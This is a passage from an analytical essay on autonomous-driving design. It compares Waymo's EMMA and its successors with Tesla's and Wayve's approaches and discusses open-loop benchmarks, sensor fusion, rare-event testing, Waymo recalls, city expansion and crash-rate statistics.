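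This is possible because cars mostly keep doing what they were doing. Suppose a car is traveling at 10 meters per second when a pedestrian steps out, and the human driver brakes at 5 meters per second squared. A blind model predicts that the car will stay at the same speed. Its prediction is off by 2.5 meters after one second, 10 meters after two and 20 meters after three, or about 11 meters on average. If this happens in one test example out of 1,000, it adds only about one centimeter to the model's overall error score. A model that would hit every one of these pedestrians could still get a better overall score by making slightly smoother predictions on empty roads.

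Open-loop testing also hides the consequences of errors. After each prediction the test returns to the recording, so a model that drifts toward the curb never has to recover. The test may also penalize good driving, such as passing an obstacle on the left when the human driver went right. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that many nuScenes scenarios "can be trivially solved by extrapolating historical trajectories" and that the benchmark's collision metric is sensitive to arbitrary settings. Open-loop and closed-loop results agreed in Waymo's scaling study, but that agreement can't be assumed to apply to a comparison of EMMA and Ego-MLP, which differ in far more than scale. The EMMA paper reports no closed-loop results.

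### EMMA's limits and its successors

EMMA processes at most four frames of video, so it has little memory of what happened earlier. It cannot use lidar or radar, because VLMs don't come with encoders for them and there is much less lidar and radar data to train on. Closed-loop tests would need the same demanding sensor simulation that Dolgov objects to in purely end-to-end systems. Checking the model's plans is also difficult. EMMA can list objects and give reasons for a maneuver, but Hwang and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees these will be consistent with its trajectory. Kendall's proposal to question a driving model in language has the same problem, since a fluent answer may not be the actual cause of what the car did.

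The model's speed is another obstacle. A faster variant without the reasoning produced three outputs per second. At that rate, a car traveling at 30 meters per second on a freeway covers 10 meters between outputs.

In later research, Waymo kept the simple training method but changed how the model represents space. S4-Driver, which Waymo researchers and academic colleagues published in 2025, also learns to plan from recorded driving without human labels. EMMA has to work out three-dimensional positions from flat image features, whereas S4-Driver converts those features into a three-dimensional volume and combines them over time. It still relies on cameras. The Waymo Foundation Model adds a sensor fusion encoder for lidar and radar, so its VLM, which grew out of the same idea, now supplies only part of the input to Waymo's decoder.

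### Can driver assistance grow into full autonomy?

On Cheeky Pint in March 2026, Dolgov described EMMA as the easiest way to get started, by fine-tuning a vision-language model to generate trajectories instead of text. He said the result drives "pretty darn well" in the normal case, which he found "mind-blowingly impressive", but is "orders of magnitude away" from what full autonomy needs. He thought it might be all a company needed to build for a driver-assistance product. Waymo has published no failure rates for EMMA on the road, so "orders of magnitude" is Dolgov's judgment rather than a measurement.

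His reasoning depends on what engineers call nines. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three nines, and Dolgov's rule of thumb is that each further nine takes ten times as much work. Karpathy, speaking to Patel, also described progress as a march of nines, but he said each one takes the same amount of work. If the third nine took one unit of work, going from three nines to seven would take four more units by Karpathy's rule and 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 by Dolgov's. A head start in driver assistance is therefore valuable if Karpathy is right and nearly irrelevant if Dolgov is. Neither man offered data for his rule, and better AI could change how much work each nine takes partway through.

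Dolgov disagreed when Collison suggested that assistance systems and robotaxis would eventually converge. He expects their sensors and products to become more alike, but regards them as separate engineering problems. He did not rule out a company getting from one to the other, though he called it "a qualitative jump". Waymo was blunter in its August post, where it called improving an assistance system into a fully autonomous one a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read that as a rebuke to Tesla, whose Full Self-Driving software learns from customers who remain legally responsible for the car.

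Kendall takes the opposite view. Wayve plans to start with driver assistance, move on to "eyes-off" driving, in which the driver can stop watching the road, and then supply driverless taxis, all on carmakers' ordinary vehicles. One of his reasons is that carmakers now build these vehicles with suitable computers and sensors. A company that follows this path also earns revenue and collects data along the way. In its early years, Waymo could do neither without paying for its own fleet.

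### Are cameras enough?

In a February 2026 post that Finviz reproduced, the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt argued for camera-only driving, saying that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" because cameras already supply enough information. People drive with their eyes, after all. Musk goes further, arguing that more sensors can reduce safety. In August 2025 he wrote on X that when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, the software has to choose which reading to use, and that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to improve safety.

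The statistics of combining measurements show when Musk would be right. Suppose two sensors estimate the distance to a car, with independent errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂. The best weighted average has an error of

σ = σ₁σ₂ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

which is always smaller than either. At night a camera might be off by 4 meters and a radar by 1 meter, and together they would be off by about 0.97 meters. However, if the software wrongly trusts both equally, the error is √(4² + 1²)/2 ≈ 2.1 meters, which is worse than the radar alone. A second sensor helps only if the system knows when to trust it. Waymo's system learns this in training, so Musk's objection is strongest against designs that choose between separate estimates.

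Dolgov accepts that human drivers show cameras can be enough for human-level driving. In a 2026 talk at Y Combinator's Startup School, which Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) quotes, he called cameras "a very reasonable way to go" for matching human performance or building an assistance product. For performance well beyond that, he said, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar detected a pedestrian that the camera barely registered. He also showed a car that drove itself back to its depot with a tree branch stuck over a sensor.

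On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov described a Waymo car in San Francisco that was edging around a stopped bus when it detected a pedestrian on the far side and slowed, before the person came into view. He suspected a coincidence until he examined the log and found that lidar pulses had passed beneath the bus and returned a faint, noisy reflection of moving feet. Better AI could not have detected the feet from a camera image that didn't show them. But Waymo selected this and the other examples, and they don't establish how many collisions the additional sensors prevent or where the performance of camera-only systems levels off.

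Kendall agrees with Dolgov on this point, although he favors the simpler architecture. Wayve trains on many sensor combinations, including cameras alone, and he thinks cameras can reach human level. He notes that human error causes around 95% of accidents, so an attentive system with human eyesight would prevent many of them. He favors adding radar and a front lidar to go beyond human level, and says the whole package, including surround cameras, costs under $2,000.

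Sensor cost matters less for taxis than for private cars because taxis drive more miles. In March, Dolgov gave figures of about 3,000 cars and 4 million miles a week, or roughly 69,000 miles per car per year. Over five years, $10,000 of sensors would add about three cents a mile, compared with about 17 cents on a private car driven 12,000 miles a year.

### Where Tesla and Wayve stand in late 2026

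Tesla now runs some of its robotaxis without a safety monitor. It opened the service in Austin in 2025 with monitors in the cars, and IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) reported in November that Fort Worth had become the seventh city without them, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles in the fleet. The fleet includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

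This rules out the strongest version of the "false summit" claim, since a company that started from driver assistance carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. It is harder to determine whether it does so safely enough to expand. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, dismissed the service in August as "basically a demo" because it had covered only 380,000 driverless miles, but James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that the total had passed one million by September 3. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that the company didn't say whether this includes supervised driving.

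Even the larger figure would be too small to show much about fatal crashes. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n per mile. For one million miles, that limit is 3 per million miles, about 250 times the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. For 10 million miles, it is still about 25 times the average. Minor crashes are frequent enough to compare sooner. Electrek calculated from Tesla's data that the company's robotaxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers, even with a monitor on board. Such ratios depend heavily on which minor collisions are counted for robotaxis and for human drivers, and this one predates most of the driverless mileage.

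Wayve is at an earlier stage. On September 3 it began offering rides in London through Uber, in what Wayve (2026) describes as the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the UK. A licensed driver stays behind the wheel, and Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, reports that the one-year trial is limited to 15 vehicles. The service can show how well Wayve's software handles a difficult city, but not how it copes without a driver ready to intervene.

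## Rare events and new cities: where the positions are tested

Dolgov's rule that each further nine takes ten times the work is a claim about rare events, and the size of a fleet determines how often it encounters them. At the 4 million miles a week he gave in March 2026, Waymo's cars encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about four times a week. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 83 years. Different kinds of rare event also add up, so if 1,000 kinds each occur once per 100 million miles, the fleet encounters one of them every 100,000 miles, or 40 times a week.

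Regulators use similar arithmetic. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. Waymo was then covering about two million miles a week, and partly for that reason the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

### Practice for events that seldom happen

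According to Scale AI's summary of a 2021 talk, Dolgov said that more data from average conditions has limited value, while data from sparsely covered situations can drastically change a model's performance. In his 2024 conversation with George, he described one way to get more of the latter, by turning a single event recorded by the fleet into thousands or tens of thousands of simulated variations. For example, a cyclist who ran a red light might arrive half a second earlier or emerge from behind a truck.

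A simulator that produces rare events this often gives a distorted picture of overall safety. The textbook correction weights each simulated scenario by how common it really is:

R = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here R is the estimated failure rate over N scenarios, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if the driver fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The scenario's frequency is p on the road and q in the simulator. Suppose the red-light cyclist appears once per million miles on the road but once per thousand miles in simulation, and the driver fails in 2% of the simulated encounters. Each simulated failure then has a weight of p/q, or 1/1,000, and the real rate is one failure per 50 million miles.

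The calculation requires an estimate of p, which is hard to get for an event that no car has recorded. Dolgov raised this problem when he asked of a "totally crazy" simulated event, "what do you do with that?" Waymo still wants to train and test on such events before a car meets one. Its Waymo World Model of 2026 generates them using Google DeepMind technology, according to Summify. Testing on these scenes can expose a weakness even when nobody knows how often they occur, but it can't establish a failure rate.

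The VLM also contributes general knowledge. In the burning-vehicle example from Waymo's December 2025 post, a planner could take the open lane and drive past, but the VLM can recognize the fire and send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or choose another route. A slow model usually has enough time to inform that decision. Waymo presented this as an illustration and gave no figures for how often the VLM interprets such scenes correctly.

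Outside researchers can test their models on rare events with WOD-E2E, a dataset Waymo released in 2025. It contains 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours, showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a route command, and predicts a trajectory. Several responses may be reasonable in such scenes, so people rated alternative trajectories. A model scores well if its prediction is close to one they rated highly.

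Poutine, a 3-billion-parameter VLM from Rowe and colleagues (2025), won that year's challenge with 7.99 points out of 10. This is a good result for the simple approach, because Poutine uses no lidar, detailed map or structured representation. But the test is open loop, and an average score can hide a few disastrous trajectories among thousands of good ones.

Dolgov's favorite example is a pedestrian behind a bus in San Francisco, whom the car detected from faint lidar reflections of moving feet. On Cheeky Pint, he used it to argue for building structure into the model as well as for using lidar. He said the intermediate representation had improved every part of the model, and that doing the same with a purely imitative black box would be "very, very difficult", though not impossible.

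The log proves that the system can do this, but not how often it succeeds or how often it brakes unnecessarily for a noisy reflection. It also doesn't establish whether the structured representation or the embeddings carried the signal. Dolgov was delighted partly because he had not known the car could do this, and engineers who didn't foresee this ability may also fail to foresee the system's worst behavior.

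### School buses

That happened with school buses, which drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature kept the Driver from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

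Waymo's engineers identified the behavior in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 to prioritize waiting for the bus. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The fault arose at the interface between prediction and a feature that engineers had designed, which is the sort of problem Kendall expects from systems with many hand-designed parts. But retraining can also make an end-to-end network worse at something it used to do well, and then there may be no identifiable feature to correct. In this case the system's structure let Waymo find the cause and fix the priority within weeks, but it didn't prevent the error. The release passed Waymo's tests, and the onboard validation layer, which is supposed to check every trajectory against traffic laws, evidently let the cars proceed.

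In a later incident, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo. The cause this time was mainly operational, although a more confident perception system wouldn't have needed to ask.

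In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 fix had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it.

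### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The failure was in how the car responded to the hazard, so better sensors would not have prevented it. Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether that response came from a learned model or an engineered rule.

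While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Such restrictions can leave riders without service. In May, Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooding (SFist, 2026).

Freeways have been harder. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that public service there began in November 2025. When Collison suggested in March 2026 that freeway driving was "all nailed", Dolgov disagreed, saying that freeways are uneventful most of the time but still have a long tail of rare events, and that errors are more serious because "everything is quadratic in speed." A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph.

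In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the Driver had failed to recognize the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Waymo's remedy included new software that improved recognition, corrected the priorities and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. It resumed freeway driving on June 25.

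The problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. At the mileage Dolgov gave in March, that is about one incident per two million miles on all roads, and the rate per freeway mile must be higher. One car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events but had no permanent remedy by the end of November.

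These incidents are the most serious evidence against Dolgov's statement in March that he saw no gaps in the core technology. Construction is a routine part of freeway driving, and Waymo had already tried to fix this failure once. The incidents show that structured representations and a validation layer are not enough when the system misjudges what the cones mean. They are not evidence for a simpler architecture, because nobody has reported how a purely end-to-end system handles the same closures without a driver.

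Waymo issued another recall on the same day, for intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions but didn't stay stopped after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6.

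In August the company had used an officer's hand signals to illustrate what VLMs add. The car in this collision apparently interpreted the signal correctly at first, so it probably failed to retain the instruction once the person who gave it was out of view. A model can interpret images well and still lack that kind of memory.

### When rare events happen all at once

The calculation of four events a week assumes the events are spread out. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stalled at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo explained afterwards that the Driver treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that the answers came too slowly.

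Suppose staff can answer 500 requests an hour and the cars normally send 300. If a power cut raises that to 800, after one hour there are 300 requests waiting, and a new one takes 36 minutes to reach the front of the queue. The fleet can get stuck this quickly even if each car is behaving sensibly.

Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages, so that they could proceed with fewer checks, and by revising its emergency procedures. The failure was mostly operational, and testing one car at a time probably wouldn't reveal it. It is relevant to any company that relies on remote help, whatever model drives its cars.

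### Operating domains and maps

Waymo faces a related problem when it expands, because a new city may contain situations that were rare or absent in the old ones. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that he thinks about expansion in terms of the operating domain, not "cities or zip codes". Waymo develops and evaluates the Driver for conditions such as freeways, snow, fog and dense traffic, then checks whether those cover the conditions in a particular city.

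The domain is also a legal limit. In a January 2026 filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo said the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved an expanded domain two months earlier. The approval added San Diego and Sacramento, among other areas, and allowed the company to use its new Ojai vehicle. The ban on freeways shrank a domain without changing which cities it covered.

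High-definition maps give the Driver information about each place in advance. In its August 2026 post, Waymo called them a powerful "prior", a term from probability for what someone believes before seeing new evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the sensor readings are if a lane is closed than if it is open. Suppose the map implies a 1 in 1,000 chance that a lane is closed, and the car detects widely spaced cones that are 200 times as likely if the lane is closed as if it is open. The odds of a closure are then about 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 17%. If Waymo has learned of planned roadwork and raised the prior probability to 50%, the same cones raise the probability of a closure to 99.5%.

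A good prior therefore helps a great deal when the evidence is weak, but an outdated one can mislead. Waymo hasn't said that its maps contributed to the freeway incidents, but its July remedy included better information about planned closures, which would help as this example suggests. The cars still have to recognize unannounced roadwork from their sensors.

### London, Tokyo and winter

On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov said Waymo could not simply put its San Francisco driver in London and go. He said the core technology generalizes well, but each new place needs data, specialization and validation. Road signs differ in London and Tokyo, for instance. He considers driving on the left "not that hard for computers", presumably because most of what a model has learned about traffic still applies when the layout is reversed.

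Dolgov credited VLMs with strong results in zero-shot and few-shot learning, which means handling new tasks with no examples or only a few. A VLM whose general training included pictures of British signs may need little driving data to interpret them. But he gave no figures, and a few examples cannot establish that a failure occurs less than once in a million miles. In June 2025 he had told The Michigan Engineer that the real challenge in expanding was less to improve the technology's capabilities than to build confidence that it could handle any situation reliably. If he is right, learning from a few examples will reduce the time needed to train a new driver much more than the time needed to validate it.

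Dolgov said that cold winter weather generalizes poorly because it affects "the entire stack". Sensors need heating and cleaning fluid, and the car has to control its motion on slippery surfaces. At 15 meters per second, a car that stops in about 19 meters on a dry road needs about 112 meters on ice if it can brake at only 1 meter per second squared. A VLM can recognize snow in an image, but the validation layer would still have to use the correct stopping distance, since a plan that is safe on dry asphalt could be impossible to carry out on ice.

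### Where the expansion stands

Dolgov said Waymo took about eight years to get from its first driverless operation to public service in four cities, and that in early 2026 it opened four more in one day. Later launches came in stages. In July, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that the company was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Public access began gradually in three of those cities at the start of September, bringing the total to 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could use the service in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio from October 14. San Diego went from supervised cars to unrestricted public access in about 14 weeks.

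Later that month, Waymo also enlarged its territory in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). This pace supports Dolgov's claim that the technology transfers between American cities. It is weaker evidence of how much work each city needs, because Waymo hasn't published the amount of local data or testing behind any launch, and the company has much more money and staff than it did eight years ago.

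There is less evidence from abroad. In March Dolgov planned to start operating in London and Tokyo during 2026, but in September Holt's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (2026) still described international service as a future step. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported in August that Waymo would begin in Germany by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, so the company still does local preparation after more than 200 million driverless miles.

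### What the crash comparison measures

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. Tsui's slides compare Waymo's record over more than 170 million miles without a human driver, through December 2025, with that of an average human driver over the same distance in Waymo's operating cities. They report 92% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, and 82% to 83% fewer that deploy an airbag or cause any injury. Summify's account of Dolgov's 2026 talk gives a newer figure of 17 times fewer serious-injury crashes over more than 220 million miles, a reduction of about 94%. Rivers cites a similar Waymo claim of 95% from September.

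These reductions are so large that moderate errors in the human benchmark would not reverse them. Deaths are harder to compare because, at the US average rate, human drivers would cause fewer than three over 220 million miles, too few to measure a difference reliably. The average human driver is also a modest standard, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

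For that reason, Dolgov told George in 2024, Waymo also compares the Driver's behavior in specific events with a model of an attentive, very good human driver. This matters for cases such as one in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. A low overall crash rate cannot show whether a careful driver, seeing children and a crossing guard nearby, would already have been going slowly enough to stop.

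The statistics also exclude most of the failures behind the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus violations or closed-lane incidents, so these failures didn't raise its crash rate, even though a car could have hit a child or a road worker. A service can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a dangerous weakness in one situation.

The comparison also cannot show which design choice deserves the credit. The crash rate reflects the whole service, including the lidar and radar, the maps, the remote staff, the maintenance and the decision to stay off flooded roads. If Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, its crash rate may change even if the model gets no better or worse. A simpler end-to-end model with the same sensors, restrictions and support might do worse, as Dolgov expects, or nearly as well. The comparison cannot settle this because Waymo's human benchmark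 includes no such system.
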